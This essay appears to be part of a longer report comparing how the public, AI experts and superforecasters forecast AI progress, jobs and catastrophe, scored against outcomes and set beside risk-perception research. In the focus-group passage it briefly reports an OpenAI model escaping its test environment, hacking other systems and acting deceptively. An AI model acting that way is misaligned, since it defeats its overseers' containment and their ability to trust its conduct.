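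The public was gloomier than the experts about some jobs but not others. About three-quarters of both groups expected fewer jobs for cashiers, but 62% of experts expected fewer for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver who told reporters he feared for his job, was closer to the experts than to most other lay people. The public was more likely than the experts to expect job losses among musicians, teachers and doctors.

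### Why people expect less from AI and worry more

The public in these surveys expects AI to be less powerful than experts do, and thinks a serious accident is about half as likely. All else equal, that should make the public less worried, but in Pew's surveys 51% of the public say they are more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 15% of experts. The public is also less likely than experts to expect AI to benefit the country.

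Part of the puzzle comes from comparing two different groups of the public. Pew in 2024 and LEAP in 2026 both asked about AI's effect on the United States over 20 years. The experts' answers were nearly the same, at 56% and 57.5% positive, but the public's were 17% and 42%. LEAP's public group is probably much more hopeful than the country, perhaps because its members enjoy forecasting or read background material first. A shift in national opinion is a less likely explanation, because only 18% of a national sample expected a positive impact over the next ten years when the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in the summer of 2026. The LEAP public group, which gave a serious accident a 35% chance, is therefore not quite representative of the more pessimistic public in the national polls.

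People in a national sample might give the accident a higher or lower chance, and a pollster could find out cheaply by asking them. The puzzle would remain even if their answer were higher, because LEAP's own public group is also less hopeful than its experts but expects fewer accidents.

The public seems to think accidents on this scale are less likely than experts do, putting the chance at 35% against the experts' 62%. People who are unsure tend to move their answers towards the middle of the scale, which might help explain why lay people gave extinction a higher chance than the superforecasters did. It can't explain the gap on accidents, because someone who privately agreed with the experts and then drifted towards 50% would never end up at 35%. The simplest explanation for that gap is that the public expects AI to advance more slowly and matter less, and weaker AI would cause fewer accidents.

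That explains the low forecasts but not the worry. Some of the worry is about harms that LEAP's accident question doesn't cover. Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at Pew, discussed its surveys with the podcast host Robert Wiblin. When Pew asked people to name the main risks of AI in their own words, the leading worries were about control and about losing human abilities and relationships, more than about science-fiction catastrophes. One schoolteacher feared that children would turn to AI whenever something was difficult and never learn to struggle through it. Wiblin said he shared such concerns but would not put them first, and he doubted that many people in the AI industry would.

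If the teacher is right, AI could do great harm to a generation of children without causing an event that kills 50 people. She could give such an event a 5% chance and still think, without contradicting herself, that AI will be bad for the country. Some people did have catastrophe in mind, though. Yam noticed that a fair number of the written answers mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

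Lay people and experts seem to differ more in how much they care about AI's effect on relationships than in what they expect it to be. About two-thirds of each group in LEAP thought AI would make people worse at forming relationships. In Pew's surveys, 57% of the public were highly concerned about people losing connection, compared with 37% of experts. The surveys were almost two years apart and their questions differed, so this evidence is only suggestive. But better forecasting by the public would not remove a difference in how much people care.

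The gap in concern about jobs has more mixed causes. For every 100 members of the public who expected fewer jobs, about 88 were highly concerned about job loss (56 ÷ 64). For every 100 experts who expected fewer jobs, about 64 were (25 ÷ 39). If the experts had kept their forecasts but worried at the public's rate, 34% would have been highly concerned instead of 25%. By this rough calculation, different forecasts account for 22 of the 31 points between the groups, and greater worry about the same forecast accounts for 9. Applying the experts' rate of worry to the public's forecasts instead splits the gap about evenly. Either way, at least half of the public's extra worry about jobs is associated with a difference in forecasts, which could turn out to be right or wrong.

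Distrust of the people in charge may help explain why people worry about AI at all, but it doesn't explain much of the difference between lay people and experts, because experts are almost as distrustful. Pew Research Center found that 53% of experts and 62% of the public had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Experts at universities were as wary of companies as the public was, with 60% expressing little or no confidence, compared with 39% of experts in private business. Similar shares of experts and the public also wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives.

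Distrust of AI companies may still affect experts and the public differently. Three-quarters of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally. Among the public, 43% expected it to harm them, 24% expected it to benefit them and a third weren't sure. Of two people who distrust AI companies, the one who expects to lose from the companies' success has more reason to be gloomy than the one who expects to do well. Both groups could be right about their own prospects, since a machine-learning researcher and a call-centre worker will probably not fare equally well. Several LEAP forecasters also doubted that the benefits of AI would reach everyone.

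Combining low forecasts with high worry is less irrational than it looks, because many people seem to think AI will be a moderately important technology that harms their work, their children and their friendships while mainly benefiting other people.

This doesn't explain why 17% of Americans told Public First that AI could destroy humanity or was almost certain to. Those answers are hard to reconcile with a belief that AI will matter about as much as credit cards, but the people who gave them aren't necessarily the ones who expect little from AI.

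### When agreement is informative

Lay people and experts give fairly similar answers on how AI will affect relationships, whether it will raise life satisfaction, and the outlook for cashiers. They are about equally concerned about false information and biased decisions, and only about one in ten of each group expects AI to be good for elections. Ordinary people have some experience of all these things, and none of the answers depends much on knowing how AI works, so a machine learning expert has no obvious advantage in predicting, for example, whether people will make fewer friends.

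The public and experts disagree about how large AI's effects will be, how soon it will master difficult work, whether it will cut the total number of jobs and how likely a serious accident is. Most of these answers depend on how capable AI will become. Truck drivers' prospects, for example, depend partly on how well machines learn to drive. The public may expect less of AI because people don't notice how much they already use it. Yam told Wiblin that nearly 80% of experts thought Americans interact with AI several times a day or more, while 27% of Americans said they did. But the experts may be judging the country by their own habits. Most people don't dismiss AI as hype, since only 21% told Pew that people were making it a bigger deal than it really is, while 36% said they were making it a smaller one.

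Extinction looks like an exception. The answer depends heavily on what AI will be able to do, yet the public's estimate of 2% was close to the AI experts' 3%. Forecasts of conscious AI show why such a match may mean little. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems (2025)*, AI researchers and members of the public estimated when AI systems with subjective experience would first appear. Both groups' medians were 2030 for a 10% chance and 2050 for a 50% chance. Both groups were probably guessing and choosing round years, since nobody has a reliable test for subjective experience and the public is unlikely to have worked out independently what the researchers knew.

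The same could be true of extinction. Small round percentages are natural answers for anyone who thinks the event unlikely but possible, and neither group has had a forecast of extinction scored. The match therefore gives a decision-maker little reason to put more trust in either the 2% or the 3%. It does show that the typical educated lay person, answering in percentages, was no more alarmed about extinction than the typical AI expert in the tournament. The superforecasters were the outliers, and anyone who relies on them to reject the public's 2% as too high should also reject the experts' 3%.

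## Whose forecasts have proved accurate

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, but lay people, experts and superforecasters have all forecast nearer events, and some of the outcomes are now known. If one group had predicted these much better than the others, a decision-maker would have some reason to trust its longer-range forecasts too.

### The first results from the XPT

By mid-2025, outcomes were known for 38 XPT questions about AI progress, nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread around the average), which could easily be due to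 chance.

Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant, so roughly 97 of every 100 participants would have beaten a typical member of the public. This gap was ten times the largest gap between groups within the tournament.

Some of the public's lower accuracy probably reflects effort more than ability, since the public only filled in a survey. The result is good evidence about quick answers from educated lay people, but weaker evidence about how well they could forecast with more time and help. It also combines all the topics, so lay people may have done better or worse on AI alone.

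Individual participants, even the good forecasters, did worse than two rules that require no judgment. One rule assumes that nothing will change, and the other extends the current trend. The institute says this is partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which then didn't happen, or about quantities that move slowly. A no-change rule does well on such questions, and it would also be right about catastrophes until the first one happened.

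Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move a forecaster from the middle of the group to about the 84th percentile. Weak evidence suggested that the median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend. A median also can't correct an error that nearly all participants make, as they did on AI.

### How both groups underestimated AI

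Four of the questions asked about AI's results on standard tests: competition mathematics (MATH), multiple-choice exams in many subjects (MMLU), reading comprehension (QuALITY) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated the probability that each group had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
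| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If we treat each row as a yes-or-no question, the experts' average Brier penalty is about 0.58 and the superforecasters' is about 0.82. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The comparison is a little unfair because progress was surprisingly fast in all four cases, but it shows roughly how badly both groups did.

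The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters. They gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did, and the ratio was nearly four for the olympiad result. The rapid improvement of large language models affected all four outcomes, so together they are probably worth little more as evidence than any one of them. Multiplying the four ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but only if the outcomes were independent.

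It also isn't clear that the experts did better because they understood AI. On climate technology, both groups were too optimistic, and the experts were further off than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Specialists may expect more from the technologies they study, which would explain why they were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

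People who followed AI closely did better over a shorter period. In the AI Digest survey that Epoch AI analysed, 421 forecasters predicted benchmark results for the end of 2025. Their median forecast was almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks, somewhat too high on one and too low on two.

The forecasters predicted how quickly AI would improve much better than how quickly people would buy it or how much the public would worry about it. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

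### LEAP's forecasts and what happened next

LEAP offers a more recent test, and it put the same questions to the public:

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 31% | Similar to experts | 27% |
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2030 | 75% | Similar to experts | 50% |
| Year AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
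| AI helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem by end of 2027 | 10% | Similar | Similar |

FrontierMath is a collection of several hundred difficult mathematics problems, almost all unpublished. In summer 2025, when LEAP asked for forecasts on only the easier levels (Tiers 1–3), the best score on them was 19%. By the end of the year it was 40.7%, above every group's median forecast. The AI Digest forecasters had predicted 40%, even though they answered several months before LEAP's panel.

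Murphy and colleagues also asked people for a level they thought the score had only a one-in-four chance of exceeding. The median expert said 41.3% and the median member of the public said 35%. The actual score was just below the expert figure and above the public one.

For the end of 2030, 23% of experts and 6% of the public gave a best guess of at least 90%, the level at which the researchers would call the test saturated. In September 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of Tier 4, which is harder than the tiers in LEAP's question. That model could almost certainly pass 90% on a sound version of the easier tiers. The small minority in each group who expected saturation were therefore right in substance, more than four years before the forecast date.

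People who correctly expected AI to master the FrontierMath problems may still lose points under the official scoring because they didn't foresee errors in the test. LEAP's rules require the Forecasting Research Institute to use the problems as they stood in April 2025 if it can. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the June revision corrected 123 problems in those tiers and removed five. If a third of the original answers are wrong, a perfect mathematician would score only about 67% on the original test.

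The eight-hour question uses a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert. They then fit a curve to a model's results to find the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time.

When the eighth LEAP wave opened in April 2026, the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened and before it closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, already above the public's forecast.

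In November METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If the 80% horizon grew at that rate after May, it would have gone from 3.1 hours to eight, about 1.4 doublings, by early October. This is an extrapolation. METR's longest reported horizon, 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, is for 50% success, and a model's 80% horizon is always shorter. Measurements on the older tasks can't give a precise answer either, because METR considers those above 16 hours unreliable. Still, 2037 now looks far too late, and the superforecasters' 2028 looks like the best of the three forecasts.

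### The Millennium Prize question

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems. Mathematicians had solved one by the summer of 2025, when participants in the LEAP survey estimated the chance that AI would solve another or substantially help solve one. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert estimate was 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave about the same estimates.

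The earlier two figures are about what we would expect if the old pace continued. One solution in 25 years is a rate of 4% a year, which gives a 9% chance of another by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030. Many of the forecasters who gave low figures mentioned this history. Extrapolating from the past had beaten individual forecasters in the XPT, but it failed here.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that a group of its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that the company checked the work in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step of a proof. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude, and Lean's community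 certified it the next day. Within about fifteen months of the survey, AI had helped solve two of the six remaining problems.

LEAP's question requires more than a proof, however. The Clay Institute must report that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and say that AI helped substantially. The help counts as substantial only if most of a panel of five specialists agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and unlikely to have existed without AI. If the Clay Institute reports nothing by the deadline, the answer is "No".

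Some forecasters gave low figures because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication. That rules out an award for either proof by the end of 2027, but LEAP's rule requires a report of a solution and doesn't mention an award, so the answer for 2027 could still be "Yes". Scientific American judged the Navier–Stokes problem solved "as written" and described a dispute over credit between OpenAI and two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge. Both mathematicians used an OpenAI model throughout, so AI played a part whoever deserves the credit.

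Expertise was no advantage on this question. The Clay Institute's president had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious on these problems. Murphy and colleagues report that one mathematician on the LEAP panel explained a low forecast for FrontierMath by being "deeply skeptical of LLMs ever being able to excel at complex math". Knowing how difficult the mathematics was may have made experts less willing to believe that a machine could do it.

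### Who changed their minds

A group that is wrong at first can still be a useful guide if it learns from its mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute found that between the first and eighth LEAP waves, superforecasters raised their average rating of AI's impact by 2040 by 0.39 points, experts by 0.20 and the public by 0.07. The gap between superforecasters and experts roughly halved. Superforecasters at first most often rated AI's impact as comparable to that of credit cards, but nine months later they most often compared it to that of electricity.

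These averages hide changes in both directions. Of the people who answered both times, 15% raised their rating by more than a point and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point. The ratings can't be scored for accuracy, because the question was how important AI will be, and people will still be arguing about that in 2040.

But the superforecasters moved in the direction that events since 2022 would suggest. In the XPT they had underestimated AI more than the experts had, and by spring 2026 they expected AI to do eight-hour tasks sooner than the experts did. The public started lowest and barely moved. It seems more likely that many lay people hadn't noticed how fast AI was improving than that they expected it to get much better at mathematics and still not matter much in daily life. The second view is reasonable, and someone who held it would have no reason to revise a rating of AI's impact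 after new test results. But the public also gave by far the latest date for eight-hour tasks, which is purely a question about what AI can do.

### Economists and households in Germany

Lay people might be expected to do better when the subject is other lay people. Grewenig, Gründler and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, tested this with surveys from 2020. The researchers asked 3,133 German adults whether the government should spend more on schools. They told one randomly chosen group what schools already spent per pupil, let another group click to find out, and told the rest nothing. Then 127 economics professors and a separate sample of 1,024 adults predicted how many people in each group would favour higher spending. (The whole survey had about 6,200 lay forecasters, but most of the others received some form of help first.)

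| Group | Favoured more spending | Economists' prediction | Lay prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No information | 77% | 65% | 47% |
| Told current spending | 59% | 49% | 41% |
| Could look it up | 72% | 53% | 40% |

The economists' forecasts were closer every time, even though the lay forecasters were predicting the views of people like themselves. Averaging more than a thousand lay answers didn't correct the error, because most lay forecasters guessed too low. The lay forecasters were closer on the effect of letting people look up the figure, which lowered support by 5 points. Their predictions implied a drop of 7 points, while the economists' implied 12. But the lay forecasters wrongly thought that letting people look up the figure would lower support slightly more than telling them.

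Economists who specialised in education did no better than the other economists, so the economists' advantage didn't come from knowing about schools. When asked how they had reached their predictions, 57% of lay forecasters described intuition or gut feeling, while 48% of economists said they had reasoned their way to an answer and 27% said they had drawn on existing knowledge. Lay people who reported making a particular effort did better, but those who searched online or said they knew of related studies did worse.

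In another experiment, the researchers told about a thousand lay forecasters that 78% of people had favoured more spending in a similar survey the year before. That was almost exactly the share who favoured it in the group that got no information, but the average prediction for that group rose only from 47% to 53%. Paying forecasters one euro for accuracy also improved their predictions, but by less.

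The study is a fairly good reason to expect that lay people will make poor use of evidence about AI even when someone gives it to them. It is a weaker reason to trust economists, or anyone else, about a catastrophe, because the economists could draw on many similar earlier surveys and there has been no earlier AI catastrophe to learn from.

### Whether accuracy carries over to catastrophe

Experts and superforecasters have a better record than lay people on near-term questions. We can extend that advantage to catastrophic risk only if short-range accuracy is linked to views about long-range risk, and the Forecasting Research Institute found no such link in the XPT. When it divided participants into four groups by accuracy, the more accurate groups did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of risk by 2100, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

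One reason is that the short-range questions did little to distinguish forecasters who were worried about AI from those who weren't. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* notes that participants agreed much more about AI's near future than about its risks. If two people give an event a 20% chance, they get the same score whatever happens, even if one expects extinction and the other a golden age.

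The questions also covered only part of the disagreement. Superforecasters were wrong about how fast AI would improve, but they could accept that without changing their views on what powerful AI would do once it existed, and their low estimates of extinction risk rested largely on those views.

There could also be a link between forecasting skill and views on risk that was too weak for the XPT to detect, though the results count against a strong one. With 169 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to stand out from chance, and 38 questions give only a rough measure of anyone's skill. Suppose 40% of the variation in scores came from lasting skill and the rest from luck. A true correlation of 0.24 between skill and views on risk would then appear in the data as about 0.15 (0.24 × √0.4).

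Other studies support the same conclusion. Epoch AI found that forecasters who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate on 2025's questions as those who expected it later. Murphy and colleagues compared lay people's LEAP forecasts with their accuracy in earlier studies and found weak correlations, none above 0.27, so past accuracy explained at most about 7% of the variation in any forecast. On the Millennium Prize question, the lay people with worse records tended to expect faster progress, and events have been closer to their forecasts.

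### What the record means for lay and expert forecasts of catastrophe

The public came in near the 3rd percentile, which might be a reason to give its estimates of extinction no weight. The XPT results weaken this argument, since participants' accuracy on near-term questions didn't predict what they thought about extinction. But the results don't refute it, because the participants were all fairly skilled, and the gap between them and the public was much wider than the gaps among them. Similarly, entrance marks may not predict which students at a good medical school will become the best surgeons, but that doesn't mean the applicants who failed would have done just as well.

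Lay people mostly expected less progress in AI than experts did, and the experts themselves expected too little. Correcting this error would lead most lay people to expect more powerful AI, and to expect it sooner. That could make them more hopeful about medicine, but it is hard to see why it would make them less afraid of a catastrophe. Dismissing their fear as ignorance would therefore require identifying some mistake behind it other than underestimating progress.

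The case for trusting expert forecasts of catastrophe is also weaker than the experts' ranking suggests. Experts sometimes gave low probabilities to advances in AI that then happened, such as 8.6% to the olympiad gold and 10% to AI helping with a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027. These two cases don't prove that the experts' low estimates of catastrophe are too low, because they are among the most striking and even well-calibrated forecasters see some of their 10% events happen. But experts' low figures about AI have not proved reliable, and a decision-maker should take that into account when using their low figures for catastrophe.

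The experts thought an AI catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely with rapid progress up to 2030 as with slow progress. AI has so far advanced faster than the median expert expected, so their forecast for rapid progress deserves more weight now than it did when LEAP began.

The next large set of XPT questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has, that will be strong evidence that the experts better judged how soon powerful AI would arrive, though the two groups could still disagree about how dangerous it is.

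## What lay fear responds to, and whether that is error

Underestimating AI progress can't explain why lay people fear a catastrophe, so anyone who calls the fear a mistake has to identify a different error. Psychologists have studied similar fears since the 1970s, when many Americans feared nuclear power far more than most engineers did.

### How people rated thirty hazards

The psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. The list included vaccinations, power mowers, handguns and nuclear power. Participants gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so an item that seemed twenty times as risky got 200.

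*Rating the Risks* compares three lay groups with a group of experts. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, ranked nuclear power first as the greatest risk, and so did a group of students. Members of a local service club ranked it eighth, and the experts ranked it twentieth.

The experts' scores followed each hazard's annual deaths so closely that the experts seem to have taken "risk" to mean annual deaths. Lay scores followed deaths only loosely. *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, reports that lay people gave estimates fairly close to the technical ones when asked about deaths directly, so ignorance of the death tolls doesn't explain why their risk scores differed. The League members even thought nuclear power killed fewer people in an average year than anything else on the list.

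Respondents were worried about an exceptionally bad year. Almost 40% expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year were disastrous, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. The US government's Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 immediate deaths and had about a one in two million chance of happening in any year. Some respondents may have been counting later deaths from cancer, but they and the experts clearly disagreed about facts as well as about what "risk" means.

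To find out what else people were responding to, the researchers had them rate each hazard on nine scales, such as how new it is and how likely a mishap is to be fatal. Many of the ratings were correlated. Risks that people take voluntarily, for example, tended to seem familiar and controllable. Factor analysis, which finds a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated ratings, reduced the nine scales to two factors. The first, "dread", covers hazards that seem catastrophic, fatal and frightening at a gut level. The second, "the unknown", covers hazards that seem new, delayed in their effects and poorly understood. Nuclear power scored badly on nearly every scale, while X-rays, which also involve radiation, did much better.

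Dread mattered most. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier lay people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study in 2013 with 75 Americans recruited online. Both factors appeared again, and participants rated handguns the riskiest item and nuclear power the second riskiest. But on average, they said nuclear power would have to be about 2.5 times safer for its risk to be acceptable, and handguns only 1.1 times safer. The answers are erratic (skiing would have to be twelve times safer), but they suggest that people don't decide whether a risk is acceptable by its size alone.

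### Where an AI catastrophe would fall

No study appears to have put an AI catastrophe on these scales. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, came close, with ratings of 1,004 sources of risk that included artificial intelligence. But "artificial intelligence" covers spam filters as well as superintelligence. Going by the wording of the scales, an AI catastrophe would probably score as follows:

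| Scale | Factor in 1978 | An AI catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kills many people at once | Dread | Yes, by definition |
| Certain to be fatal | Dread | Yes, by definition, in the case of extinction |
| Causes gut-level dread | Dread | Uncertain |
| Involuntary | Unknown | Yes, for almost everyone |
| New | Unknown | Yes |
| Poorly known to science | Unknown | Yes, since experts disagree widely |
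| Poorly known to those exposed | Unknown | Yes |
| Delayed | Unknown | Uncertain |

On the ninth scale, respondents rate whether people can protect themselves by skill or care. People mostly can't protect themselves that way against an AI catastrophe, and later studies count lack of control as part of dread.

An AI catastrophe would therefore probably score at least as badly as nuclear power, but two of its worst scores would be true by definition. A person who dreads human extinction because it would kill everyone has not misjudged how bad it would be, though she may be wrong about how likely it is.

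People seem less afraid of AI than these scores suggest. In an earlier YouGov poll about nine ways humanity might end, 44% of respondents thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, compared with 70% for nuclear weapons and 67% for a world war, which are both older and more familiar dangers. The same poll found that 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. If AI frightened people mainly because it was unfamiliar, the second group should have been more worried. Researchers at the University of Zurich found that most people worry more about AI's immediate harms than about a future threat to humanity, according to Neuroscience News.

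The "unknown" factor may be weaker than the early studies suggested. Hussain and colleagues examined 1,004 risks instead of 30 and again found a dread factor, but newness and lack of knowledge no longer formed a clear second factor.

### How different experts really are

The contrast between first place and twentieth rests on just 15 experts from various fields. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed the nine studies that had compared experts' judgments of risk with the public's and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods. In the later ones, experts also differed from the public in social and demographic traits that affect how people judge risk. Pew's comparison of AI experts with the public has the same problem, since its experts were mostly men.

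Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002) ran a better test in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments*. They asked insurance underwriters, who assess such risks for a living, and university students to estimate how often people die from various causes. The underwriters were only slightly more accurate. Both groups overestimated the chance of dying but ranked the causes well. This suggests that experts can share the public's errors about rare deaths. It doesn't mean that lay people forecast as well as experts, because the public did far worse than the participants in the XPT.

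Sjöberg (2006) argues in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* that experts judge most risks much as the public does, but rate the risks they are responsible for managing as drastically smaller than the public does. So if nuclear engineers rate nuclear risks lower than the public does, their responsibility for managing those risks could explain the difference as much as their knowledge does.

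Sjöberg also objects that dread and novelty explain little of why people fear what they do. This seems to conflict with Hussain and colleagues, who could explain about 82% of the variation in perceived risk using the nine scales. But they were predicting the average rating of each hazard, and averaging removes most of the differences between people. Suppose dread explains only 20% of the variation in one person's ratings, and the other 80% is peculiar to her. In the average of 100 people's ratings, the peculiarities mostly cancel out, and the share explained by dread becomes

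0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8/100) ≈ 96%

Dread could therefore be a good guide to which hazards a country fears and still reveal little about why a particular voter fears AI.

The typical college graduate in the XPT's public survey gave about the same probability of extinction from AI as the AI experts did. This research starts from the premise that the public is more alarmed than the experts, which therefore may not hold for AI extinction. The fear that needs explaining is mostly that of the large minority who think extinction is likely or nearly certain.

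### Three ways fear can mislead

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a study in which students and members of the League of Women Voters learned that car accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and then estimated deaths from 40 other causes. They thought accidents killed as many people as disease, which actually killed about 15 times as many. They also thought homicide killed about as many as stroke, which actually killed 11 times as many.

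The researchers then looked at two newspapers on opposite coasts and found the same bias. Both ran about three times as many articles about homicide as about deaths from disease, though disease killed almost 100 times as many people. People's estimates correlated strongly with the number of deaths each paper had reported (0.89 and 0.85), even after adjusting for the true death rates. The papers may have misled their readers, or editors may have printed what readers already cared about.

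Nobody can remember an AI catastrophe, so the examples that come to mind are films and smaller incidents. In July 2026 the research firm Engagious tested messages about AI risk on focus groups of liberals and conservatives, citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), liberals found the warnings fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced them with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident. Many were horrified, and risks that earlier groups had dismissed as scaremongering now seemed plausible.

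This looks like the availability heuristic, especially since participants began mentioning *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, though the August script had itself brought up Hollywood. But the story also contained real information about what AI systems will do. Slovic and colleagues suggest that an accident can likewise matter for what it reveals about future trouble, whatever its death toll. Their example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which caused no immediate deaths but greatly changed the industry. To separate the effect of the information from that of the drama, Engagious would need to give another group the same facts in dull prose. The firm was also looking for messages that would win support for AI safety rules, and focus groups are small, so its results are better for suggesting explanations than for confirming them.

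Availability can also make people too calm. In another experiment, people looked at a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and estimated what share of failures came under "all other problems". When the researchers removed three of the main branches, the estimate for that category should have risen from about 8% to 47%, but it only doubled. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches. Similarly, people who can't picture how AI would kill a tenth of humanity may give too little weight to ways nobody has thought of yet, and experts are probably prone to the same error.

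The affect heuristic is a different habit, in which people consult their general good or bad feeling about something to judge both its risks and its benefits. In 2000 Melissa Finucane, Slovic and two colleagues gave people information about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology, for example that nuclear power has large benefits. People told this tended to rate its risks as lower, although they had learned nothing about the risks. In a separate experiment, people who had to answer quickly were more inclined to see risky things as useless and useful things as safe.

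Anger about a new data centre near home might therefore make someone think extinction more likely, and enjoying a chatbot might make someone think it less likely, though neither feeling is evidence about extinction. But an earlier study that Slovic and colleagues cite found that only some people judged this way, while others readily saw the same activity as both dangerous and useful. The heavy users in YouGov's poll were more worried about AI than non-users, which also doesn't fit the theory well.

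Sunstein named the third habit "probability neglect". When an outcome causes strong emotion, people focus on how bad it is and hardly consider how likely it is. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee tested this in 2001 by asking people what they would pay to avoid a 1% or a 99% chance of something unpleasant. For a $20 loss, the typical answer was $1 at 1% and $18 at 99%. For a painful but harmless electric shock, it was $7 at 1% and $10 at 99%. If avoiding a nearly certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance of one should be worth about 10 cents, so people were offering about 70 times too much.

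A voter who wants to stop AI development whether the risk is 1% or 10% might be making the mistake of ignoring probability, or she might have a threshold. If she thinks no company should run even a one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone, both figures are far too high, and she has no reason to react to the difference. A pollster could test this by randomly splitting a sample into three groups, telling them that the risk is 10%, 1% or 1 in 10 million, and asking whether development should stop. Equal support in all three groups would be evidence that people were ignoring probability. If support fell only in the last group, people would be applying a threshold.

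### Sunstein and the correction of fear

In *Laws of Fear* (2005) and *Misfearing* (2006), Sunstein argues that habits like these cause people to fear small dangers and ignore large ones, so a government that simply follows public fear will spend money where it saves few lives. He wants officials to use scientific evidence and cost-benefit analysis, and to respond to people's values without adopting their factual mistakes. He accepts that people may reasonably care more about some kinds of death than others.

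This approach needs a measure of how large a danger really is. The usual measure is the expected number of deaths, as the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson explains in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*. If a project has a 1% chance of killing five people and a 2% chance of killing one, the expected number of deaths is 0.07 (0.01 × 5 + 0.02 × 1). Studies of risk perception typically judge lay opinion against such figures.

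Sunstein's approach works fairly well for the 17% of Americans who told Public First that AI was almost certain to destroy humanity. The median estimates of experts and superforecasters are nowhere near certainty, and people are often wrong when they feel certain. In one experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, people choosing the more common of two causes of death were right only 73% of the time when they gave odds of 100 to 1. An official could reasonably tell the 17% that few forecasters agree with them.

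It is hard to say what lay people should believe instead. After the Forecasting Research Institute's long argument about AI, the concerned participants put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and the sceptical ones put it at 0.12%. Even the reactor study, which assessed machines that already existed, was less reliable than its odds of two million to one suggested. A later official review concluded that the study had certainly understated its margins of error, but could not determine by how much.

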